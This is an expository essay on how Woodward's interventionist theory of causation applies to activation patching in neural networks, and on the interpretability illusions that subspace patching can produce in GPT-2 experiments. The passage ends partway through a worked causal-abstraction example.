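# Ideal interventions on neural networks and the interpretability illusions they still permit

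## What an ideal intervention is, and how a network patch meets the definition

An ideal intervention is a change to one variable that overrides the variable's usual causes, affects the outcome only through that variable, and is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) builds a theory of causation on this idea. Roughly, one thing causes another if an ideal intervention on the first would change the second. Scientists who study medicines or economies can only approximate such an intervention, using randomised trials and careful controls. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. Researchers can carry out an ideal intervention on a network almost exactly by pausing its computation partway through, overwriting a value, and letting the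 computation continue.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned, use such interventions constantly. They form a hypothesis about what some part of a network does, overwrite that part, and check whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, they tend to conclude that they have found the part responsible. But the new value can reach the output along a route that the network does not normally use, so the experiment can succeed even though the hypothesis is false. People in the field call such results interpretability illusions, and they may occur even when the intervention fully meets Woodward's standard.

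### Woodward's conditions

The definition of an ideal intervention has to distinguish causes from mere signs. For example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings on a storm, so the needle predicts storms well, but pushing it doesn't start one. Philosophers who think of causes as ways to manipulate effects therefore count the needle as a sign of the storm, not a cause.

The difficulty is to say what counts as manipulation. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective means by which a free agent could bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry by Woodward himself, gives two cases in which a free action misleads. In one, an experimenter looks up the air pressure and then freely sets the needle to match it, so needle and storms stay correlated. In the other,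 an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because of the placebo effect. The entry therefore replaces free action with four conditions on an intervention I that changes X, where the question is whether X causes Y:

1. I alone settles the value of X. Whatever normally determines X loses its hold.
2. I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
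4. I leaves Y's other causes at the values they had, except for those on the path from I through X to Y.

The placebo breaks the second condition, and the experimenter who consults the air pressure breaks the third. The book's last condition, as Baumgartner paraphrases it in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, is that the intervention must be statistically independent of every cause of Y that does not lie on a path through X. None of the conditions requires a person to act, so a lightning strike can be an intervention if it has the right causal history.

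Woodward then defines causation in terms of interventions. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X will change Y (or the probabilities of Y's values) when all the other variables in the set are held fixed at some value. Total cause is a looser notion that doesn't require holding the other variables fixed. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y in the background circumstances of interest. Part of the theory's appeal is its account of explanation. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) sets out the view that causal information explains because it answers questions about what would have happened had things been different.

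Under both definitions, X is a cause if at least one change to it would change the effect, however rare that change is. For X to be a direct cause, this need only hold under one setting of the remaining variables, which may also be rare. The current in a household circuit is therefore a cause of the fuse blowing, even in a house where the current never gets near the fuse's limit.

A genetics example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the existential form of Woodward's definition admits causes that are normally inactive. Gene complex G1 produces some trait. A second complex, G2, is inactive while G1 is active but produces the trait if G1 fails. A geneticist who knocks out G1 sees no change in the trait and might wrongly conclude that G1 has nothing to do with it. If the geneticist instead holds G2 inactive and varies G1, the trait changes. It also changes if the geneticist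 knocks out G1 and varies G2. Woodward's definition therefore correctly counts both complexes as causes of the trait, although only G1 produces it in an organism that nobody has altered.

The word "possible" in Woodward's 2003 definition has caused more trouble than the word "some". Baumgartner finds three readings that fit the definition's wording. On the weakest, any variable that nobody could intervene on would count as a cause of everything, including itself. He takes Woodward to have meant the strongest, which requires that the intervention is possible, that the other variables can stay fixed, and that Y changes. In a 2008 paper, Woodward changed his position and held that a causal claim without a possible intervention is ill-defined rather than false. Whether an intervention is possible matters a good deal for minds and brains, where it may be impossible to change a mental state without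 changing the physical state that underlies it. It matters less for neural networks, because a researcher can intervene on nearly anything in them. The problem arises there only when two variables overlap, so that changing one also changes the other. The intervention is then fat-handed, meaning that it changes other causes of the outcome besides its target.

### Brains and networks compared

Neuroscientists have long intervened on nervous systems. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner mention drugs that target particular receptors, stimulation that excites or suppresses a small area of the brain, gene knockouts, and optogenetics, in which light activates genetically modified neurons. They also compare disabling units in a network to studying brain lesions. These techniques have taught neuroscientists a lot, but any of them can fail to meet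 Woodward's definition.

An electrode breaks the first condition because it adds current to cells that still receive signals from their neighbours, so it is not the only source of their activity. Lesions and drugs can break the second. A lesion can sever nerve fibres that merely pass through the damaged area, so the patient loses an ability that the area itself did not support, and a drug can bind to receptors in several places. The third fails when the disease that caused a stroke has also harmed other tissue, or when doctors give larger doses to sicker patients. The fourth fails when swelling around a fresh lesion presses on healthy tissue, and when the rest of the brain reorganises over the following weeks, because the lesion's effect is then measured in a changed brain.

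Sometimes no physical process could carry out an ideal intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, for example, but anything massive enough to move the moon would probably pull on the oceans as well. Woodward argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the causal claim still makes sense, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if the moon were moved without anything else acting on the tides. In a neural network, we can make this kind of change directly and observe the result, so we don't need a theory to predict it.

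The reason is easiest to see in the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work on causal models is probably the most influential. Pearl writes a causal system as a list of equations, one for each variable:

X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)

Here Pa_i stands for the direct causes of X_i that the model includes, and U_i for the influence of everything it leaves out. An intervention replaces the equation for X_i with X_i = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. A neural network is already a set of such equations. Each activation, a value the network computes on the way from input to output, is a deterministic function of earlier values, specified by the weights. There is no U_i, because nothing outside the program enters the calculation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats a network as a causal graph from inputs to outputs, with components such as neurons as the nodes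 and the connections between them as the edges. Unlike a causal graph in biology, which is a conjecture, this graph is given by the program itself.

A network patch meets all four conditions. The code replaces the value that the network computed for X, so the usual causes of X no longer affect it. The inserted value enters the calculation only at X, which the researcher can confirm by reading the code. The new value typically comes from a separate run on a different input, and that run does not otherwise affect the current one. Every activation not downstream of X keeps its previous value, which the researcher can check by comparing each number. Later parts of the network may respond to the change, and may even offset it, but the definition permits this because they respond through X.

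The input is a common cause of X and Y, since nearly everything in the network depends on it, but the researcher can see it and holds it fixed. With random word selection turned off, the same input also gives the same output every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The researcher can therefore run the same network on the same input with and without the intervention. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain, and Millière and Buckner write that these techniques give a degree of control that they cannot currently hope for with biological networks.

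It is also easier to check that something is an intervention on X in a network than in a laboratory. The check requires already knowing a fair amount about other causal routes, for instance that the drug has no side effect on recovery. Woodward concedes that this makes his theory non-reductive (it explains causal claims by means of other causal claims). In a laboratory, this background knowledge can be as hard to get as the result itself, but in a network we can read it directly from the wiring.

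### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Millière and Buckner liken the stream to an addressable memory, in which different components write to and read from different subspaces.

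Two kinds of component write. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares one token's query with the keys of others, and brings over a weighted sum of their values. Some heads learn recognisable tasks in training. For example, given the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "cat" and raises the score of that word, "sat".

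The other component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately. It expands the stream's vector into a larger set of hidden neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and uses a second matrix, the down-projection, to shrink the result back to the stream's size. If a is the vector of hidden activations and W is the down-projection matrix, the layer adds Wa to the stream, ignoring a constant term.

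Because W maps a large space into a smaller one, it must send many directions to zero. The set of vectors n with Wn = 0 is called the null space of W. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons and the stream has 768 dimensions, so the null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Adding any vector n from the null space to a gives W(a + n) = Wa. The hidden neurons change, possibly by a great deal, but the rest of the network receives the same vector as before. The activations may still vary with the input along a direction in the null space. Such a direction is disconnected, meaning that someone who reads the neurons can learn about the input from it even though the output does not depend on it.

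### Patching a whole state

The standard intervention on these parts is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during a run with stored activations from a run on a different input. The technique is also called causal tracing and resample ablation, among other names. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the field's methods, proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

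Millière and Buckner explain patching with a pair of prompts. In run A, the prompt is "The capital of France is", the model answers "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. In run B, the prompt is "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". The researcher then repeats run B but replaces the activation at one chosen site with the stored one from run A. If the model now answers "Paris", or if the score of "Paris" rises markedly relative to that of "Berlin", the site carries information that affects the answer. Repeating this at many sites shows where patches have an effect. This method is called whole-state patching because the researcher replaces everything at the chosen site.

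Let h_A and h_B be the state of the network at layer l in the two runs, and let g be everything the network computes after that layer. The unpatched output for B is g(h_B), and the patched output is g(h_A). *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) measures the causal effect as the difference between the two. A patch can be too large to be informative. If h includes the residual stream at every position, then g(h_A) is the output of run A, and the model will output "Paris" regardless of how it works internally. Patches are informative when they cover less than that, for example one position or one attention head.

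A patch can replace an activation with a value borrowed from another run, with zero, or with the average over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers borrowed values and reports an argument from earlier work that zeros and averages push the network too far from the activations that can actually occur. The site does take a borrowed value on some real input, but by design it would not take that value on the present input, and the value may never occur together with the activations around it.

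### Patching a direction

Whole states are often too coarse to match the variable that the researcher has in mind. Single neurons don't match it either, because a neuron usually responds to several unrelated properties and the network spreads a single property over many neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that many forms of patching fall under one scheme if one takes subspaces as the basic units of representation. In that scheme, patching a neuron means patching along that neuron's axis.

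For a single direction v, a vector of length 1, subspace patching works as follows:

patched activation = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v

The product v·act_B is how far the activation in run B extends along v. The formula replaces that amount with the amount from run A and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. To patch several mutually perpendicular directions, the researcher does the same for each.

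A made-up example with two neurons shows what this does. Let act_A = (5, 0), act_B = (0, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·act_A = 3 and v·act_B = 4, so the patch subtracts v from act_B and yields (−0.6, 4.2). As intended, the patched activation now agrees with run A along v and still agrees with run B at right angles to v. But the first neuron, which was at 5 in run A and 0 in run B, is now at −0.6. Changing only the coordinate along v has produced a combination of neuron values that occurred in neither run.

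Researchers can choose the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS). They first state a hypothesis as a small causal model. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. Run A has the input 1, 2, 5, so S is 3. Run B has the input 4, 4, 1, so S is 8 and the answer is 9. If some direction carries S, then patching it from A into B should give 3 + 1 = 4, which is neither run's correct answer. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the direction by gradient descent, the method of small successive corrections also used to train networks, until patched outputs match such predictions as often as possible.

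Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs whose output matches the hypothesis's prediction. If the output matches for 930 of 1,000 pairs of problems, interchange accuracy is 93%. Millière and Buckner take 100% to indicate an exact causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model predicts the results of matching interventions on a network. They take lower scores to indicate degrees of approximation.

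### Two claims that a patch can support

Philosophers who write about interpretability have mostly been enthusiastic about intervention methods, mainly because the older methods were weak. The most common older method is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that probing can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. They imagine somebody throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent it.

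Interventions are supposed to close that gap. In their chapter on interventionist methods, Millière and Buckner follow the philosopher Harding in holding that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent. Probes give evidence about only the first condition, and interventions give evidence about the second. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg shifted its internal representation of an empty square towards "occupied by the current player", and the model's predicted moves changed to match. Millière and Buckner conclude that the represented board state causally determines the model's outputs, and more generally that such methods are evidence against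 the view that neural networks are inscrutable black boxes.

"Changing this changes the output" is a causal claim of the kind Woodward's definition covers, and a patch that satisfies the four conditions seems to establish it about as firmly as any experiment can. "This is where the network does it" is a localization claim, meaning that a given part is where the network carries out a given function in normal operation. The two sound alike, and writers conflate them. A textbook-style passage in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) first says that patching can support definitive causal claims, then says that a patch which restores the correct output can verify whether a component is "responsible" for a reasoning task, a word that fits either claim.

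A mechanism that can produce an effect may not be the one that normally produces it. If a car with a manual gearbox has a flat battery, friends can push it until it is rolling, and when the driver releases the clutch, the turning wheels start the engine through the gears. The wheels really do cause the engine to start, but it would be wrong to conclude that cars usually start this way, because the starter motor normally turns the engine. Repeating the push would not correct the mistake, because the push would keep working.

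Millière and Buckner recognise that an intervention might itself produce what it appears to reveal. They describe an experiment in which Li, Nye and Andreas studied language models that had learned to follow descriptions of coloured liquids in beakers. The experimenters combined a model's internal encodings of two texts, each describing a different beaker being emptied, and the model then tended to write instructions consistent with both beakers being empty. The same procedure failed on a similar network with random weights. This sensible control makes it unlikely that the patch alone had supplied the information. However, it cannot distinguish the routes that the trained network normally uses from those it has but does not normally use, because a random network has neither. At the end of the chapter, Millière and Buckner list interpretability illusions among the problems they expect the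 new methods to bring.

Inferring the localization claim from the causal claim requires further premises about how the network behaves without intervention. The patched variable must vary across ordinary inputs in the way hypothesized. On those inputs, it must also influence the output through the same pathway that the patch used, so that pathway cannot be dormant, meaning inactive on ordinary inputs. If the claim is that the network performs the function only at this site, the researcher must also rule out other sites that would pass the same test. Woodward's four conditions do not establish these premises, because they concern the relation between an intervention and the variable it changes, and his definition of a cause requires only that some intervention on the variable would change the effect.

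## The view that patching can create the pathway it seems to find

Subspace patching can make a network behave as if a variable had changed, even when the patched subspace plays no role in how the network normally handles that variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) first made this argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and supported it with a worked example and experiments on two language models. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) adds Atticus Geiger as an author. Geiger was also the first author of the paper that introduced DAS, the search method the argument mostly concerns.

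None of them thinks researchers should give up subspace patching, since a successful patch may have found a direction the network really uses.

### How two inert directions combine

A patch along a direction v can change the output only if the two runs differ along v, since otherwise the patch changes nothing, and if a change along v can reach the output. If v encodes a variable that the network uses, it has both properties for that reason. But v can also combine two unrelated directions that each supply one of the properties.

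The first is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but cannot affect the output, such as one in the null space of an MLP layer's down-projection.

The second is a dormant direction, which hardly varies across natural inputs. Patching its value from one randomly chosen input into another almost always leaves the output roughly the same, but setting it to some other value would change the output substantially. Whether a direction is dormant depends on the set of inputs, so one that is dormant on sentences about people's names might be active on computer code.

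Let d be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Their sum, scaled back to length 1, is

v = (d + m)/√2

Write D for the difference between the two runs along d, that is, d·act_A − d·act_B. The runs barely differ along m, so the difference between them along v is D/√2. Putting this into the formula for subspace patching gives

patched activation = act_B + (D/√2)v = act_B + (D/2)d + (D/2)m

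If these are the hidden neurons of an MLP layer with down-projection W, then Wd = 0, and the layer's output becomes

W(patched activation) = W(act_B) + (D/2)Wm

The last term is new. Patching along d alone would not produce it, because W maps any change along d to zero, and neither would patching along m alone, because the two runs have nearly the same value along m. In a patch along the sum of d and m, the difference between the runs along d determines how far the activation moves, and part of that movement is along m.

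An equal mixture of the two is also the most effective. If v makes an angle θ with d, the patch moves the activation along m by D·cos θ·sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest patch in a layer like this would therefore tend towards a direction that is about half disconnected and half dormant. We can check this prediction in real networks.

### A network with three hidden units

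The smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2·h2 + h3

The network copies its input, x, to its output through h3. The first unit, h1, also holds a copy of x, but its connection to the output has weight zero, so it is disconnected. The second unit, h2, connects to the output with a weight of 2 but is zero on every input, so it is dormant.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x' = 3. The hidden states of the two runs are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3).

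| What we patch | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| h1 and h2 together, in full | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces the same output as patching h3, the unit the network normally uses, but it leaves h3 at 1. The extra 2 in the output comes from h2, which now holds 1, a value no input gives it.

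Most of the obvious checks would not reveal the mistake. The direction passes an interchange test for every pair of inputs, because the output is always x'. A probe would also succeed, because the coordinate along the direction is x/√2. The effect is not suspiciously large or small either. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, it is exactly the effect of replacing the whole hidden state.

Patching h1 and h2 together does expose the illusion. The plane they span contains the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, yet patching the whole plane leaves the output at 1. This is because the plane also contains the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. As the last row of the table shows, patching along that direction lowers the output by 2, while patching along the first raises it by 2. Patching the whole plane makes both changes at once, and they cancel. On natural inputs, the coordinates along these two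 directions always change together in this way, so neither ever affects the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes would make (1, 1, 0)/√2 look like the faithful direction and the others like the odd pair, so their case depends on what happens in networks with recognisable parts.

### Two sites in GPT-2 Small

The first real test used GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna", the name that occurs only once. The task was a good choice because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out, mostly by patching whole components, how the model does it.

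On their account, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use it to attend to the other name and copy that name to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed almost nothing to the task.

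Makelov, Lange and Nanda used DAS to look for the position signal at the last token, first in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, where earlier work suggested they would not find it. They also looked in the residual stream just after layer 8, because any signal passing from the first group of heads to the second at that token must go through it. They patched between pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause. The right answer is the same in both prompts, but transferring the position signal should make the model favour the repeated name by misdirecting the name movers.

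They measured success mainly by the percentage fall in the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the repeated name's. A fall of 0% means the patch had no effect, 100% means the two names score equally, and more than 100% means the repeated name tends to score higher. They also reported interchange accuracy, which here is the share of patches that made the model choose the repeated name.

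| What they patched | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: interchange accuracy | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction that DAS learned | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

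Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. But patching all 3,072 neurons, which also replaces everything the direction carries, made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The same pattern appears in the toy network, where patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole space that contains it has none.

The third row reports a test that we call the null-space removal test. The researchers split the learned direction into a part inside the null space of the down-projection and a remainder outside it, and patched along the remainder alone. The part inside the null space cannot influence the output, so if the direction carries a variable that the network uses, discarding that part should make little difference. Patching along the full MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching along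 the remainder reduced it by only 13.5%. For the residual-stream direction, the reduction changed much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Two further measurements support the diagnosis. The learned MLP direction has a length of about 0.65 inside the null space and 0.75 outside it, close to the equal split that the theory predicts. The part inside the null space also separates the two name orders much more clearly than the part outside it. In normal runs, the MLP's output to the stream along the direction that most influences the name movers depends weakly on name order. After the patch, this dependence is strong and reversed.

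The match with the toy network is imperfect. A completely dormant remainder would have had no effect, but this one lowered the logit difference by 13.5%. The layer 8 MLP probably carries a little of the position signal in normal operation, and the patch produces far more of it than the layer ever does.

The two sites are also less comparable than they appear in the table. No direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is disconnected from everything downstream, because the later attention heads together can read all of it. The researchers therefore treated a direction as disconnected if the three main name movers cannot read it when they form their queries. This is a reasonable but inexact stand-in, and the supposedly disconnected part of the residual-stream direction still produced a fall of 13.9%.

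#### Could the result be an accident of the search?

DAS might have overfit by finding a direction that works only for the sentences in its training data. Makelov and colleagues therefore tested the direction on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in that data. When they deliberately trained on sentences containing only two names, the learned directions did much better on the training data than on the full test set. Even then, the largest effects came from layer 8 and nearby layers that also carry the position signal, and DAS could not produce a comparable effect in an arbitrary layer.

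Alternatively, the MLP may really represent name order, but in more than one dimension. A search for a 100-dimensional subspace gave a somewhat stronger effect, with a fall of 62% and an interchange accuracy of 13%. The researchers then split each of the 100 directions into its parts inside and outside the null space, and patched the full span of the 200 resulting directions. This is equivalent to patching the whole plane in the toy network. The fall shrank to 17% and interchange accuracy dropped to 2%. The same procedure barely changed the results for a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

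Perhaps the most striking control used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual size. The researchers ran DAS on this layer's hidden neurons and added the change that the patch made in its output to the output of the real layer 8 MLP. They found a direction that lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the trained MLP. A layer with random weights cannot have learned to represent name order, so the patch must succeed because of the layer's position in the network, where it receives a stream that already contains the signal and can write to a stream from which the name movers read. This control is much more demanding than that of Li, Nye and Andreas, who randomised the whole network, because here the rest of the network still works.

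A sceptic might object that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% is too low for anyone to mistake for a success. The researchers reply that four heads write the position signal and three heads mainly read it, so we should not expect a patch to a single component to flip the answer. The average logit difference is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. Reducing this difference by 46.7% would leave odds of about 6 to 1, so the model would still choose correctly, but three components with this effect would change its choice. I think this is a fair answer for a circuit with so many parts, but it means the direction would only have fooled people who measured logits. We need the experiments on facts for an example of a patch that changes the model's answers.

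### Facts and weight edits

The larger GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts like these that the model recalled correctly, covering eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they ran DAS on the hidden neurons of an MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name, looking for a direction that would make the model place one landmark in the other's location.

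The patches often changed the answer outright. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction inside the null space, and replacing the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect. The difference between the two landmarks' activations aligned closely with the null-space part (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment) and much less with the rest (about 0.4). These results are clearer than those on names, but the test is easier to pass because a direction that DAS has fitted to one pair of facts only has to work for that pair, whereas the name direction had to work on unseen sentences.

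The experiment is also relevant to methods for editing facts stored in a model. ROME, published by Meng and colleagues in 2022, replaces a fact by changing the down-projection W of one MLP layer to W + pqᵀ, where p and q are vectors. For a hidden activation a, this adds (q·a)p to the layer's output. The edit is called rank-one because the added output is always a multiple of p.

Like the edit, a patch along one direction adds a multiple of a single vector to the layer's output. Patching from run A into run B along v adds ((act_A − act_B)·v)Wv. If we set p equal to that vector and choose any q with q·act_B = 1, the edited layer produces exactly the same output as the patched layer at that token. The edit is permanent and applies to every token, so it could have other effects, but Makelov and colleagues found negligible differences between the two interventions in practice.

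Going from an edit to a patch is harder. A patch can only move an activation as far as the two runs differ, which is often too little to match a ROME edit. The researchers therefore used a more flexible intervention, which subtracts (v·a)v from the activation, where v can have any length. It closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the null-space part of v, the intervention produced less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

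This near-equivalence offers an explanation for a puzzle from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), in which Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether ROME works best in the layers where a fact seems to be stored. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by adding noise to the subject of a sentence and then restoring the original activations in a few MLP layers at a time. If this brought back the right answer, they counted the fact as stored around those layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that popular editing methods target.

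ROME still achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the method's default, how strongly a fact seemed to be stored correlated slightly negatively (−0.13) with how well the edit worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the storage measurements raised this to only 94.8%. Success rates this high left little variation to explain, so the correlations are probably less informative than the fact that edits succeed at so many layers.

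Makelov and colleagues argue that edits succeed in these places because an edit can create a pathway through an MLP layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. This is acceptable as editing, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but it does not show that the edited layer stored the fact. The explanation is plausible, but they showed the mechanism only in GPT-2 XL and in a limited range of layers, so some of the successful edits in GPT-J may have worked differently.

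*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem in attention heads. It started from an earlier result in which changing 16 of a model's 1,024 heads made its answers more truthful. With the original method of changing activations, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones, which seemed to be good evidence that truthfulness is located there. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the change for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the chosen one, and both did about as well as optimizing across all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient on their own. These experiments weaken the inference from a successful edit to a location, though they don't identify a dormant pathway.

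### Why such directions should be common

The evidence comes from only two tasks, but Makelov and colleagues also give a general argument that most transformers should contain directions like these. Suppose that an early component writes a feature into the residual stream along a direction r, a later component reads it, and an MLP layer between them plays no part in the task. That layer is then likely to contain both ingredients of such a direction.

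The dormant direction exists because the down-projection W can write to any direction in the stream. The researchers confirmed this for GPT-2 Small, where W has full rank. Some combination of hidden neurons therefore produces r. Since the layer doesn't take part in the task, that combination should hardly vary with the feature on natural inputs.

The disconnected direction exists because the layer reads the whole stream, including information it doesn't use. Its first matrix also has full rank, so the feature survives the first step. Experiments suggest that the feature mostly survives the nonlinear function that follows, too. A linear readout of the hidden neurons recovered on average 71% of the variance along randomly chosen directions in the stream. When the researchers added a two-valued feature with a hundredth of the stream's usual size, a simple classifier recovered it from the neurons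 87% of the time. The null space takes up three quarters of the neurons' dimensions, and further measurements suggested that much of the information survives there too.

Networks seem to use only a small share of their components for any one task, so many MLP layers should be in this position. This argument is admittedly informal. It gives good reason to think that misleading directions exist in many layers, but a researcher will be misled only if the search picks one of them. The argument doesn't show how often that happens, which is an empirical question.

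### Whether the MLP takes part after all

Another reading of the experiment on names is that the layer 8 MLP may contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel each other out, like the two diagonal directions in the toy network. Patching the whole layer would then have no effect because it changes both, and patching one would reveal a real mechanism that the coarser method misses. Makelov and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and they admit that it is hard to say what the true explanation of a network's behaviour would be. Researchers have also found whole attention heads that work against each other, so cancellation is plausible in general.

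They still think the cancellation reading is less likely. The random-weights control shows that the direction would exist whatever the MLP had learned, which makes it hard to argue that the layer implements a mechanism. Strong effects that cancel almost exactly also seem unlikely to be common. And if the general argument is right, every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, so accepting the cancellation reading each time would mean that all of these layers take part in the task, which would be surprising.

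These are arguments from plausibility, and they assume that attention heads and MLP layers are sensible units for an explanation. The researchers defend this assumption. They argue that heads tend to move information around in the text, while MLP layers tend to recall facts. Critics reject the word "illusion" and regard such results as ordinary discoveries about how networks distribute information.

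### Searching in bottlenecks

The practical advice is to run methods like DAS at a bottleneck, a point that all the relevant information has to pass through. The main example is the residual stream at a given token. The MLP direction could mislead because the real signal bypassed the MLP through the stream, so a patch could make the layer add a second, artificial signal. When the stream itself is patched, no earlier component can send the signal around the patch at that token.

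Makelov and colleagues also recommend looking beyond the final output, as they did when checking the residual-stream direction. They computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. They also measured each earlier component's output along the learned direction and found that it differed between the two name orders only for the four heads from the original account. These checks gave them evidence about the normal pathway before and after the patched site, which the patch alone could not provide.

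Nearly every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it. A patch at this bottleneck can therefore show at which layer and token a variable is available, but finding which component computed it takes further work. Patching there may also be an incomplete safeguard. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that the residual-stream direction, too, has a larger effect than a patch of the whole site, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

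## The view that these effects are legitimate causal findings

Some of the researchers who developed DAS think "illusion" is the wrong word. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that a patch which changes the output as predicted has revealed something true about how the network distributes information, even if part of the patched direction lies in a null space. The dispute is friendly. Makelov and colleagues commented on a draft of the reply, and Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the peer-reviewed version of the paper it criticises.

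The reply's two main arguments are that the definition of an illusion includes directions that everybody accepts, and that the illusions in GPT-2 result from how the experimenters trained and scored their directions. Both rest on the view that a correct explanation of a network should be a causal abstraction of it.

### Agreement under intervention

Causal abstraction compares two causal models. The low-level model is the network, with all its neurons, and the high-level model is a short algorithm that a person can follow. An alignment connects the two by assigning each high-level variable a group of low-level variables and a map that translates the group's values into values of the high-level variable. It leaves out any remaining low-level variables.

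The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. We can intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or we can translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm:

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω translates interventions and τ translates the resulting values.

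A small example shows why intervention matters. Suppose three researchers disagree about what one hidden unit, u, carries in the earlier network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The first thinks it carries a + b, the second b + c, and the third only a, with the rest of the network adding whatever is missing. All three algorithms give the right sum on every input, so checking its outputs cannot show which one the network uses.

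In an interchange intervention, the researchers store the value of u from a run on 1, 2, 5 and insert it into a run on 4, 4, 1. They then make the matching change in each algorithm.

| What u is supposed to carry | Its value on 1, 2, 5 | What 4, 4, 1 still supplies | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3 | c = 1 | 4 |
| b + c | 7 | a = 4 | 11 |
| a | 1 | b + c = 5 | 6 |

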